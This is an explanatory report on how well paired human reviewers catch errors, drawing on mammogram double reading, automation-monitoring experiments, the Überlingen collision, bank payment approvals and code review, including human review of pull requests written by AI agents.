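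In mammograms, dense tissue can hide a tumour from everyone who looks at the image. The cancers on which readers in England disagree are also harder to detect than average. Invasive tumours that only the second reader detected measured 14.2 mm on average, against 16.7 mm for the others. In Norway, one of the two radiologists had judged the mammogram normal for 23% of the cancers found at screening. These cancers had a median size of 11 mm, against 14 mm for those both radiologists flagged. The rarity of cancer may also make the two readers more likely to miss the same cancers, because it can lead both to demand more evidence before they flag anything.

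The English data allow a rough estimate of ρ. Among the women whose second reading was blind, screening found 3,355 cancers, of which the first reader detected 3,066 and the second 3,226. Another 768 women had interval cancers within three years. Many of those tumours were invisible at screening. Gommers (2026), in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, cites studies in which 17% to 58% of interval cancers were visible on the earlier images in hindsight. If both readers missed those visible cancers, ρ was between 0.33 and 0.62, and the pair missed about four times as many cancers as independent readers would have.

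This estimate is probably somewhat too high. It assumes that both readers missed every visible interval cancer, but one reader may have flagged some of them before an arbitrator dismissed them. In Norway, about 13% of interval cancers were in women whom the consensus discussion had cleared. Tumours are also easier to see in hindsight, because the person looking already knows there is one to find. Most other fields have no equivalent of interval cancers, so they have to estimate what both reviewers missed by re-examining samples.

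Blinding removes only the part of the correlation that comes from copying. The rest shrinks only if the second reader finds different cases difficult, perhaps because they have different training, use different information or are an AI system. *Optimizing the pairs of radiologists that double read screening mammograms* (Gommers, Abbey and colleagues, 2023) tested the simpler idea of pairing readers according to how many women they flagged and how many cancers they detected. In data on 3.6 million examinations from Sweden, England and Norway, none of six pairing strategies did significantly better than random pairing. Putting two strong readers together made a strong pair but left weaker readers to work with each other.

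That result doesn't rule out gains from more varied pairs. Two readers with the same catch rate can miss quite different cancers, and the pairing strategies didn't consider which cancers each reader missed. Because only two people had read each examination, the researchers also couldn't see how another pair would have judged it.

### What an extra catch costs

A second reader has to look at every woman's mammograms to find the few cancers that the first reader missed. The table shows the average extra work per cancer that only the second reader found. The calculation uses an assumed reading time of one minute and applies the 3.4% disagreement rate in Cooper and colleagues' data to the English cohort.

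| Per extra cancer found | England, arbitration | Netherlands, recall if either says so |
|---|---|---|
| Extra readings | 1,284 | 1,207 |
| Reading time | 21 hours | 20 hours |
| Disputes to arbitrate | about 44 | none |
| Change in false alarms | 9.7 fewer | 6.5 more |

The Dutch rule saves arbitrators' time but causes more false alarms. Each false alarm puts a healthy woman through further tests and anxiety, and may make her less willing to attend again. If an arbitrator needs five minutes per dispute (an invented figure), English arbitrators spend nearly four extra hours per additional cancer, or 11 hours if a panel of three decides. This extra time avoids about 16 false alarms compared with the Dutch rule, though the two programmes also differ in other ways.

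Arbitrators mostly review women who do not have cancer. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, report on 401,682 English women whose mammograms were each read by two people who could not see the other's decision. The readers disagreed about 14,262 of the women, and only 680 of those had a cancer that doctors found at that screening or by the end of the next one. Disagreement was more common when at least one reader had a high recall rate. Retraining a few readers who recall too many women could therefore reduce the number of cases that need arbitration.

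The threshold for a discussion matters even more. In Norway, a case goes to a consensus discussion if one or both readers rate it "probably benign" or worse. About 103 women per 1,000 needed a discussion, roughly three times the rate of disputes in England. An organisation that lets reviewers register mild doubts should expect a similar load and plan staff time for it.

Coolen and colleagues put the total cost of the Dutch screening programme at €66 per examination in 2014, with less than 10% going to the radiologists who read the mammograms. If the two readers cost the same, the second adds at most €3.30 per woman, or about €4,000 per extra cancer, before the cost of investigating false alarms. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, a Spanish analysis of 28,636 mammograms, found no significant gain in detection and concluded that double reading was not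 cost-effective, according to Coolen and colleagues. But a series of that size contains only about 140 cancers, so the analysis could easily have missed a 10% gain, which would be 14 cases.

These sums also give every cancer equal weight. In the English cohort, 30.5% of the cancers that only the second reader detected were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 22.0% of the others. Some in situ cancers would have become dangerous, and screening is meant to find those early. Treating the rest does the woman no good because they would never have harmed her, but screening data can't show which ones they are. Where reviewers can judge an error's severity, as they often can with software faults or loan files, they should record it for each error that only the second reviewer caught. If those errors are mostly trivial, the second reviewer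 may do more good on other work.

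## Two people answerable for one decision: control rooms and banks

Two people in a control room or payments department often share one job and answer jointly for the result, unlike the two readers of a mammogram, who each give their own verdict. This arrangement makes social loafing more likely. If both loaf, the organisation employs two people but gets only as much attention as one would give. The usual explanation for loafing is that people put effort into a shared task only as far as they expect their own effort to matter. One careful person can usually verify everything an automated system does, so someone with a partner may reasonably feel unnecessary.

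### Watching the same machine

Psychologists at the Technische Universität Berlin have measured this loss directly. Their participants ran a simulated chemical plant, where they had to do sums to order chemicals, exchange coolant and monitor an automated controller, all at once. The controller would report, for instance, that it was about to cool an overheated chamber. To verify the report, a participant had to click open two raw readings. If the participant did nothing, the case disappeared after five seconds.

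In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey gave 36 people 144 such cases over 48 minutes. Some worked alone. The researchers told the others that a crewmate behind a partition was monitoring the same controller, and that a case would count for both if either checked it. People working alone fully checked 112 cases on average, and people with a partner checked 85, about 25% fewer. At least one member of the pair checked 125 cases, not significantly more than one person checked alone.

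With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of 13 cases. But the gain should have been larger, because two people who each checked 112 cases independently would together have covered about 137. Two people who each check 85 should cover about 119, slightly fewer than the pairs did. The shortfall therefore arose because each partner checked fewer cases, not because partners checked the same cases more often than chance would predict. This reduced the gain from adding a second person by about half.

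The loss also grew during the session, as people working alone checked slightly more cases over time and people with a partner checked slightly fewer. Most of the pairs' early lead had gone after about eight minutes. Both groups still rated their own motivation about equally high, so a pair will probably tell a manager that they are still trying even when they are checking less.

The controller never made a mistake in that experiment, so it measured people's effort but not whether they caught failures. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) had included surprise failures, and found that people with a partner were more likely to miss them. People in a third group, who also had partners but expected the researchers to track each person's monitoring and report it back, loafed less.

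Dietlind Cymek tested that remedy again in two experiments, published as *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). People who shared the task and expected only a team result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two together caught no more than one person did. Those who expected individual feedback checked about as carefully as people working alone, and two of them together found more failures than one person. The feedback was due only after the experiment, so expecting it was enough to make them check more carefully.

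### When loafing cancels the second person

A 25% loss need not wipe out the benefit of a partner. If a lone reviewer catches a share *p* of errors, and partners each catch a quarter fewer and miss independently, the pair catches

1 − (1 − 0.75*p*)².

This is more than *p* unless *p* is above 89%. The table's last column also assumes a modest correlation between the partners' misses, using the formula from the discussion of double reading.

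| One person alone catches | Pair, full effort | Pair, each catching 25% fewer | The same pair, misses correlated at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 61% | 56% |
| 60% | 84% | 70% | 65% |
| 80% | 96% | 84% | 79% |
| 90% | 99% | 89% | 85% |

Loafing does the most damage on tasks that one person would do well alone, because a second person has little to add. On hard tasks, though, even two reviewers who loaf do better than one diligent reviewer.

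Later work fits this pattern. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people search images for rare targets, one inspector after the other. In the last part of one experiment, people working alone found 36% of the targets and pairs found 67%. Neither inspector searched significantly less than someone working alone, even when the second could see the first one's marks. These participants had no other tasks, and Cymek suggests that loafing may be worse when people are busy. That would match the early experiments on complacency, where operators neglected to monitor reliable automation only if they had something else to do. But the studies differ in several ways, and nobody has varied workload alone.

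Pairs do not seem to resist automation bias any better than individuals. In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) had 48 two-person crews and 48 individuals fly a simple simulator. An automated aid missed six events and gave six wrong instructions, but participants could check it against instruments that were always right. Crews and individuals were equally likely to overlook the missed events and to follow the wrong instructions. A display prompt to verify the aid's instructions made no difference.

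Teaching participants about automation bias reduced one kind of error. They followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, against 3.8 after ordinary training, but they overlooked just as many events. The experiment did not measure how much each person checked. The crews may have loafed, or both members may have trusted the aid for the same reasons, in which case extra effort from the second person would not have helped much.

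Accountability also has a mixed record outside Berlin. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that imposing it on airline pilots in a simulator had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful. A memo declaring both partners responsible would probably do little. The Berlin participants had a more concrete expectation, that someone would look at their individual performance.

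### Sagan's argument against adding guards

Engineers like redundancy because the failure rates of independent components multiply. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that people do not behave like independent components. Officials had responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 by adding guards at American nuclear sites, and Sagan warned that more guards could make the sites less secure.

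Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, summarises three ways in which adding safeguards could make a system less safe. One event or weakness can defeat several safeguards together, as when damage to one part of a DC-10's fuselage cut all three of its hydraulic lines. People shirk when they know others are checking. People who feel safer also take more risks, for example by running a machine past its first limit because they expect a second one to stop it.

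*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) examines a model Sagan used to illustrate shirking. In the model, a single guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn thought it more plausible that each added guard would multiply everyone's effectiveness by a constant, such as 0.85 or 0.95. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

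| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition multiplies by 0.85 | Each addition multiplies by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In Sagan's version, the chance of success collapses because six guards each do nothing, which is hard to believe, while in Bunn's versions it levels off. Both men had to guess the rate of shirking, and Bunn pointed out that no public data existed on it. The Berlin experiments have since produced a multiplier of about 0.75 for a second person who expects no individual feedback. That is worse than either of Bunn's guesses, but adding the second person would still raise the chance of success from 75% to 81%. No experiment of this kind covers a fifth or sixth person.

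In every column, the second person adds more than anyone after them. An organisation worried about a weak pair should therefore try to restore the effort of those two before adding a third reviewer. Shared weaknesses are a bigger threat than shirking alone. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) reports a simulation of Sagan's mechanisms in which common failures made the system worse as guards were added, while shirking made it inefficient and aggravated those failures. The simulation shows only what follows from its assumptions, however.

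Norman offers the Genesis spacecraft as an example of shirking. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews, but it crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed its switches upside down. Norman suspects that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to notice the error. The crash alone doesn't show this, because all the reviewers may have worked from the same misleading information, in which case a smaller group would have missed the error too.

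Bunn also described how extra people can help each other. Guards who expect to lose a fight may run away, so reinforcements can make each of them more effective. But expanding a force hurriedly can mean longer shifts, shorter training and weaker background checks. Bunn recommended staging mock attacks on forces of different sizes to find out whether adding guards helps. The equivalent test for reviewers is to plant errors, first with one person on duty and then with two.

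### Two controllers and one piece of sky

Air traffic control reduces the temptation to loaf by giving the two people different jobs. At the Zurich centre in 2002, each sector had a radar controller and a planning controller.

- The planning controller worked from printed strips, which arrived about 20 minutes before a flight entered the sector and showed its route, height and expected times. If two flights were due to cross without enough separation, the planner had to tell the radar controller.
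- The radar controller watched the aircraft on the screen, spoke to the pilots and issued instructions.

The planner and the radar controller could catch the same danger, but from different evidence and at different times. The planner can spot a conflict before either aircraft appears on the radar screen, while the radar controller can see that a pilot isn't following the plan. Because they use different evidence, they should be less likely to both miss the same conflict. The planner also can't assume that the radar controller has already done the planning.

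On the night of 1 July 2002, one controller was doing both jobs. A passenger jet and a cargo plane, which had both been flying at 36,000 feet, collided at about 34,900 feet near the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators, describes what happened in the control room:

1. The second controller went to rest in a lounge about 20 minutes before the collision. Controllers did this routinely when traffic was light, and managers had tolerated it for years.
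2. Technicians were reorganising the radar system. Their work disabled the visual warning of conflicts and, for several minutes, the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres.
3. An unexpected late flight needed guidance into Friedrichshafen. The remaining controller had to handle it at a second workstation, on another frequency and with a different map scale, and spent time trying to telephone the airport.
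4. The controller noticed the converging aircraft too late to keep them safely apart, and told the passenger jet to descend.
5. The aircraft's own collision-avoidance systems had meanwhile begun instructing the cargo plane to descend and the passenger jet to climb. The crew of the passenger jet continued to follow the controller, so both aircraft went down.

A planning controller would have had the strips for over 20 minutes. They showed both flights at the same height but didn't mark where the routes crossed. The investigators concluded that at least one more controller should have been working at that sector. The controller needed a colleague mainly to notice the conflict, since in their view he could easily have resolved it alone if he had noticed it sooner.

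An assistant, several technicians, a system manager and a controller sent by management to coordinate the technical work were also in the room, but none of them was watching the traffic. Nobody had trained the assistants to do so, and they avoided commenting on controllers' decisions because some controllers thought this overstepped the assistants' role. The coordinator had no instructions to help with traffic, and the controller handling it didn't know why the coordinator was there. When an audible conflict alarm sounded 32 seconds before the collision, nobody present heard it.

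A controller at the neighbouring Karlsruhe centre received a conflict warning about two minutes before the collision, and staff there tried 11 times to telephone Zurich. They could in theory have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the rules required them to coordinate with the responsible controller first. A second reviewer provides no protection if they can neither reach the first nor stop the action. The passenger jet also received contradictory instructions. The investigators found the international rules on the collision-avoidance system incomplete and partly contradictory, so it was unclear whether this second safeguard took precedence over the controller's instructions.

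The disaster shows how a controller working alone can miss a conflict, but not how often a second controller would catch one. Several other safeguards failed that night, and any one of them might have prevented the disaster had it worked. Zurich had also used one controller at night for years, and estimating the benefit of a second would require counting dangerous errors on nights with one controller and on nights with two.

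### A second controller at midnight

The United States adopted two-person night shifts after a series of lapses in 2011. At Reagan National Airport near Washington, two airliners landed without help from the tower because its only controller had fallen asleep. The controller was a 20-year veteran working a fourth consecutive overnight shift, according to AVweb's *Babbitt “Outraged” Over Sleeping Controller*. The transport secretary ordered a second controller for the midnight shift there.

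In April, the lone controller at Reno-Tahoe fell asleep and was out of contact for about 16 minutes while a medical flight was trying to land. The pilot was in touch with a regional radar facility and landed safely. The government immediately added a second midnight controller at 27 towers that had been using only one.

The same announcement, the US Department of Transportation's *The FAA Announces Additional Staffing at 27 Control Towers*, also listed lapses that occurred while colleagues were present. In Seattle, a controller fell asleep during a morning shift while two others handled arriving and departing aircraft. In Lubbock, Texas, two controllers on a midnight shift failed to hand over a departing flight, and another centre had to try repeatedly to reach them about an arriving flight.

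The Seattle case can count for or against pairing, because having colleagues present did not keep the controller awake, but two of them were there to handle aircraft. A second controller on the same roster may be just as tired, but can answer the radio if the first falls asleep. These incidents don't show how much less often a pair goes silent than a lone controller, because the announcement doesn't give the number of uneventful shifts under each arrangement.

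John Mica, the chairman of the House transport committee, objected to doubling staff at quiet airports when busy ones needed them. He put an average worker's salary and benefits at $161,000 a year (Associated Press, 2011). If a controller works 225 shifts a year, covering one extra position every night takes about 1.6 people, so covering the 27 towers would cost roughly $7 million a year. The second controller protects against incapacity even without improving any decisions. An organisation whose reviewers can safely stop the queue to sleep doesn't need that protection.

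### Maker and checker at the bank

Banks use pairs mainly to control irreversible actions. A four-eyes rule requires a second person to approve an action before it takes effect, and the usual version for payments separates a "maker" from a "checker":

1. The maker enters the recipient, account, amount and date from a customer's instruction.
2. The software holds the payment and prevents the maker from approving it.
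3. The checker compares the entry with the instruction, then releases the payment or sends it back.
4. For large or unusual payments, a more senior person also has to approve.
5. After release, other staff compare the bank's accounts with what should have happened.

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banking supervision, told banks in 1998 to separate conflicting duties. This principle is broad, and banks mostly decide in their own procedures which payments need a second or third approval.

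Citigroup has had two major failures of this control. In August 2020 it meant to pass on about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent them nearly $900 million, mostly its own money. According to the federal court that heard the dispute, the bank's software could make the interest payment only if staff entered it as a repayment of the whole loan and diverted the principal to an internal account. Diverting the principal required changing three settings, but the maker changed only one, and both the checker and a senior approver believed that this was enough. The software warned that money would leave the bank, but didn't show how much. Staff discovered the mistake the next day. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and the bank established its right to the money only on appeal, in 2022.

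The other error happened in April 2024, and the Financial Times reported it in February 2025. Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. An employee had used a rarely needed backup screen on which the amount field already contained a row of zeros, and had not deleted them. A second employee checked the entry and missed the error. A third noticed a problem with the bank's balances 90 minutes after the credit appeared. The bank reversed the credit some hours later, and no money left Citigroup.

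In both cases the approval before release failed, but the later comparison of accounts worked. Newspapers have no reason to report the payments that checkers stop, so these two failures don't show how often the control usually catches errors. They are more useful for comparing possible fixes.

For the $81 trillion credit, the checker could have typed the amount from the customer's instruction without seeing the maker's entry. The software would have compared $280 with $81 trillion and blocked the credit. Two people are very unlikely to make the same typing error, and the checker can't do this job by glancing at a screen and clicking "approve".

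Retyping would not have caught the error in the Revlon payment, because a checker who shared the maker's misunderstanding would have chosen the same single setting and the two entries would have matched. More effort might not have helped either, since the approvers may all have looked carefully. The second person needed to check what the payment would do. If the software had required the checker to enter how much money should leave the bank, the checker would have typed about $7.8 million. The software could have compared that with the nearly $900 million it was about to send, and the mismatch would have exposed the error.

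### When a partner is willing to help

A second approver is also supposed to prevent deliberate wrongdoing. Bunn mentions the two-person rule for handling nuclear weapons, under which nobody is ever alone where a single insider could cause a catastrophe. Russia's nuclear weapons guards follow a three-person rule.

The strength of such a rule depends on who picks the partner. Suppose 5% of the staff in a department would approve a fraudulent payment for a share of the money. If the software assigns the checker at random, a dishonest maker has a 5% chance of getting a willing one. If the maker can choose among 20 colleagues, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The 64% figure exaggerates the danger, because the maker also has to find that colleague without alerting an honest one. But when pairs are regular, the maker has months to find out whether the checker would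 agree.

Sharing a decision may change people's willingness to take a bribe, which the calculation treats as fixed. Someone who would refuse a bribe alone might accept if a colleague does too, since each can then feel less responsible. Someone tempted to accept might instead refuse because they fear what their partner will think. A four-eyes rule therefore shouldn't be an organisation's only defence against bribery. Random assignment and a later check by someone outside the pair make collusion harder in either case, and also help against honest mistakes.

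### Giving each partner something only they can do

The simplest way to prevent loafing is to split the task, so that one person checks the recipient and the other checks the amount. Neither can then rely on the other, but each fact is checked only once. If each person misses 20% of errors, 20% get through. Two people who both check everything at full effort and miss errors independently would let through only 4%. With the Berlin rate of loafing, they would let through 16%, and if their misses also had a correlation of 0.2, about 21%. In that last case, a full double check catches no more errors than a split one and takes twice the work.

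A sensible compromise is to divide the routine facts between the two people and have both check, by different methods, the few where an error could do serious damage. For a payment, the maker can enter the details while the checker independently states the recipient and the total that should leave the bank. This resembles the Zurich arrangement at full staffing, where two people looked for the same conflict, one in the flight plans and the other on the radar screen.

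Each named person should be responsible for a specific duty. The procedure might, for instance, make the checker responsible for the recipient and the total, and the maker for everything else. It should also specify who takes over when one of them leaves the room. At Zurich, the controller who stayed took on four roles, and nobody decided which of them could safely go undone. A better rule would have stopped the technical work, or kept the second controller in the room, until one person could handle what remained. Software approval systems can similarly hold high-risk actions while only one reviewer is available.

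Reviewers can get individual feedback only if the system records each person's checks separately. In the Berlin experiment with 144 cases, a check by either partner counted for both, and many organisations likewise record only that a payment passed. If the software stores each person's verdict before showing them the other's, investigators can later tell who caught an error and who missed it. Reviewers should then receive their own results, for example on planted errors. The Berlin participants responded to the promise of feedback alone, but their sessions lasted about an hour, and people who never receive the promised results will presumably stop expecting them.

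The records should cover makers as well as checkers. A maker who knows that someone will retype the amount may become careless, which is Sagan's third mechanism on a small scale. If a department used to find 5 wrong amounts in 1,000 entries and finds 15 after introducing retyping, probably either its makers have become less careful or the old checkers were missing two-thirds of the errors. The department can find out which by comparing a sample of the makers' original entries from before the change with the customers' instructions.

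Every extra step also gives busy people a reason to get round it. Norman observes that the most dedicated workers prop open locked doors, because the lock keeps them from doing their jobs. In a payments department, the equivalent is a maker who knows the checker's password. A bank that requires retyping for every $20 refund encourages this kind of workaround, so it should reserve the requirement for payments large enough that staff can see the point.

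## Assigning reviewers in software code review

Many software teams have their own four-eyes rule for changes to a program. Developers call this code review, and it usually works like this:

1. The author submits the change with a description and an account of how they tested it. On GitHub, a popular site for sharing code, this package is a pull request.
2. Software runs automatic tests and highlights the lines that the author added or removed.
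3. The author, or a program, picks one or more reviewers.
4. A reviewer reads the change, comments on particular lines, and either approves it or asks for corrections.
5. After approval, the author merges the change into the main program.

A bank's checker can verify an amount by retyping it from the customer's instruction, but a code reviewer's check depends on careful reading. Because a reviewer can click "approve" in a second without reading the change, a team has to decide how many people should review each change, who they should be and how much to give them at once. The team also needs a way to notice when reviewers have stopped reading.

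### One reviewer or two

Companies used to inspect code in formal meetings of several people. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections in Large Scale Software Development* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) tested whether the extra people were worth having. During a commercial project, the researchers randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers from a pool of 11 experienced developers to each inspection. Some code went to two separate teams, and sometimes the code's author had to fix the defects the first team found before the second team began.

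None of these arrangements significantly changed how well reviewers detected defects, but some combinations made inspections much longer. In a follow-up analysis, the researchers found that differences between reviewers, code authors and pieces of code explained much more of the variation in detection than the structure of the inspection did. The evidence comes from one project, so it doesn't prove that a single reviewer is as good as four, but it gives teams little reason to assign four.

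Rigby and Bird (2013), in *Convergent Contemporary Software Peer Review Practices*, compared projects at Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD with open-source projects and with older inspections at the telecoms company Lucent. Despite their different settings, the projects had converged on similar practices, typically with two reviewers per change, so using two reviewers appears to be practical in many workplaces. The study is weaker evidence of how many defects two reviewers catch, because it used proxies for the number of defects found.

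The approval rule can matter more than the number of reviewers. If two independent reviewers each miss 20% of defective changes, 4% get through when both must approve. If either approval is enough and the author can ignore the other reviewer's objection, 36% get through, compared with 20% for a single reviewer. In practice, an objection that arrives in time usually holds up a change. But an author in a hurry can merge on the first approval, before the slower reviewer responds, so a team needs to require both approvals to benefit from a second reviewer.

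### A named person or a whole team

At Meta, authors can send a code change to a whole team for review, and each member may then assume that someone else will read it. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, tested a remedy on 12,500 authors, randomly split into two equal groups. In one group, whenever an author named only a team, software also assigned one person, chosen at random from the three reviewers it rated most suitable.

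Time in review, which includes waiting and reading but not the time authors spend on corrections, fell by 11.6%. The time reviewers spent looking at each change did not differ significantly between the groups, so there was no sign that they rushed. One developer worried that named reviewers would neglect their other reviews, but changes that already had a named reviewer did not take significantly longer.

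Meta's trial shows that naming a reviewer gets a review finished sooner. It measured speed and viewing time but not defects caught, so it is unknown whether a named reviewer also reads more carefully. In the Berlin experiments on social loafing, people with a partner checked more when they expected feedback on their individual performance, but Meta's trial named a reviewer without promising such feedback. A team could test whether naming helps by planting errors in changes with and without a named reviewer and comparing how many are caught.

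Meta also tried to spread the work more evenly. Its software normally ranked candidates by a score that predicted who would review a change. In a trial with 28,000 authors, the researchers kept the top five candidates but reordered them for half the authors, using

adjusted score = original score / *e*^(0.1*w*),

where *w* is the candidate's recent workload, based on time spent reviewing over the past seven days. When they replayed 1.2 million past reviews, the workload of the top-ranked person fell by 73%. In the trial, it fell by only 18%. Authors chose the top name for 20% of changes instead of 30%, apparently because they skipped people who had time but lacked expertise. Time in review did not change. Microsoft had reported reviews 14% to 21% faster with a similar system, while Ericsson had dropped its own after finding no benefit.

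A rota that assigns reviewers instead of suggesting them would spread the work more evenly, but it would sometimes send a change to someone who doesn't understand it. A lasting solution requires more people who know the code.

Software of this kind can also strengthen familiarity between authors and reviewers. The most important factor in Meta's ranking, with a weight of 34%, was how long the candidate had spent looking at the same author's earlier changes. Having worked on the same files counted for only 5%. A program that learns from past reviews will therefore tend to keep the same pairs together, which is the opposite of rotation. Choosing at random among several suitable people, as Meta did for changes sent to a team, makes those pairings slightly less frequent without giving the work to a stranger.

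### How much to read at once

In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed programs whose developers had recorded how fast they reviewed their own work. They found that slower review removed a larger share of defects, even after they allowed for differences in ability. Developers who reviewed 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects in their code.

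Jason Cohen of SmartBear, which sells review software, studied about 2,500 reviews at Cisco and reported the results in *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006). Reviewers found fewer defects per line in larger changes, and Cohen recommended reading no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. The advice is sensible, but larger changes may have had fewer defects per line to find, because they often contain repetitive code.

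The order of the files also matters. In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues found that across 219,476 pull requests, files near the top of the list received more comments than files further down. They also planted two defects in different files and asked 106 people to review the code. The file's position made no difference for one defect, but the odds of finding the other were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first. If half the reviewers would find that defect when its file came first, about 26% would find it when the file came last.

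Two reviewers could therefore start from opposite ends of the list of files. Reversing the order made practically no difference in English breast screening, but the readers there did not detect fewer cancers as they went through a batch. Authors can also put the riskiest file first or submit it as a separate change.

Smaller changes don't reduce the total amount of reading, which is growing quickly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) tracked 337 regular contributors to open-source AI projects. The median contributor submitted 6,260 lines of changes in the first quarter of 2024 and 17,720 in the second quarter of 2026. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 31 hours to read the earlier quarter's changes and 89 hours to read the later quarter's, or nearly seven hours a week for each contributor. The real need is lower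 because the counts include deleted lines and machine-generated files that a reviewer can skim, but it has probably still grown a great deal. Teams that can't find the time have to decide which changes to read slowly.

### Noticing approval without reading

Viewing time reveals the hastiest approvals. Rigby and colleagues note that SmartBear's software has recorded it since 2006 to identify reviewers who looked at a change too briefly for its size. Even at 1,000 lines an hour, a 400-line change takes 24 minutes to review, so an approval after one minute is worth questioning. A long viewing time is weak evidence of careful review, because the reviewer may have left the page open while away.

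Approval rates can show a trend over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared the earlier and later halves of the reviews done by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests written by AI agents. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient across the board.

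Yu and colleagues' figures can't separate complacency from justified trust. The researchers favour habituation as the explanation, mainly because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But an approval naturally comes with fewer comments than a request for changes, however carefully the reviewer has read. Reviewers would also approve more and comment less if the agents' code improved. The agents received updates during the study, which had no measure of code quality.

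The researchers suggest rotating reviewers, showing them their approval trends alongside defects found later, and taking a second look at long runs of approvals. How long a run should be before it triggers a second look depends on how often changes deserve approval. If 40% of changes deserve approval, a perfect reviewer has about one chance in 10,000 of approving ten in a row. If 90% do, the chance is 35%, and it falls to 1% only for a run of 44. A team that investigates every run of ten could therefore waste most of its effort on careful reviewers of good code.

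The wording of review comments may also help reveal complacency. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) tested whether comments on agents' code become perfunctory before approvals rise. Fixed word-based measures could not track this change, partly because reviewers focus on different things, such as naming or tests. Sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of text as numbers, worked better because they allowed each reviewer's comments to be compared with that reviewer's earlier ones. A shift in meaning could still reflect a new kind of work rather than less care.

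These signals are easy to collect because the software already stores the data, but none measures the share of errors a reviewer catches. They are most useful for deciding whose reviews to examine or where to plant errors.

### How people review code written by agents

Estimates of how often people review agents' code depend heavily on which projects researchers include. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on GitHub. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review and 22.7% had reviews only from other AI agents. People visibly took part in the remaining 15.9%.

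Much of this reflects the projects themselves rather than neglect of AI-written code in particular. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, humans visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. The researchers counted a silent approval as no review, so the true shares are probably higher.

In those shared projects, 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a command to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% of those on human-written pull requests. A team that measures scrutiny by counting comments should exclude these instructions.

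*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the agents' pull requests that developers merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for human-written pull requests. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this runs opposite to the habituation that Yu and colleagues reported. Both findings can be true, because more pull requests can get a review while regular reviewers approve them more readily.

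Agarwal and colleagues also found that 40.1% of the agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had started the agent. The equivalent figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. Under a four-eyes rule, the developer should not count, because whoever instructs the agent is like the maker of a payment.

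Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether developers understand the AI-written work they are responsible for. Their study covers 2,135 projects from 224 organisations and counts a change as reviewed if someone other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks. People reviewed about 80% of changes without detected AI use, roughly the same share as in early 2024, before coding agents were common. The rate was lower for changes with detected AI use, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. In the June 2026 figures, this gap disappears when the researchers give more weight to projects with more regular contributors.

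| Merged changes in June 2026 | Reviewed by a person, each change counted equally | Reviewed by a person, projects weighted by contributors |
|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 78.8% | 78.2% |
| Detected AI use | 71.2% | 78.1% |
| Very high-volume accounts | 19.8% | 43.9% |

The gap must therefore come mostly from projects with many changes per contributor. In a typical contributor's project, people review AI-written changes about as often as other changes.

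The last row covers 42 accounts that merged at least 300 changes in some quarter. Bodkin and colleagues call them fleet operators, but defined the group by volume and did not check whether AI agents wrote the changes. The human review rate for these accounts has stayed below 30% since February 2026. In projects active throughout the study, the typical rate was about 40%, compared with about 50% for such accounts in early 2024, so newly added projects explain part of the decline. These accounts still matter more than before, because their share of merged changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%.

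Reviews can also become less thorough. In early 2024, reviewers wrote about four comments per thousand lines. By June 2026 they wrote 1.8 on changes without detected AI use and 1.4 on changes with it. Most of the fall comes from longer changes, though Bodkin and colleagues take it as a sign of reduced attention. Their data imply that the average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from 366 lines to 603, while comments per change fell only from about 1.4 to 1.1. Changes with detected AI use averaged 772 lines and also received about 1.1 comments each. Reviewers may have read every line and found little wrong, but at 200 lines an hour, 772 lines would take almost four hours.

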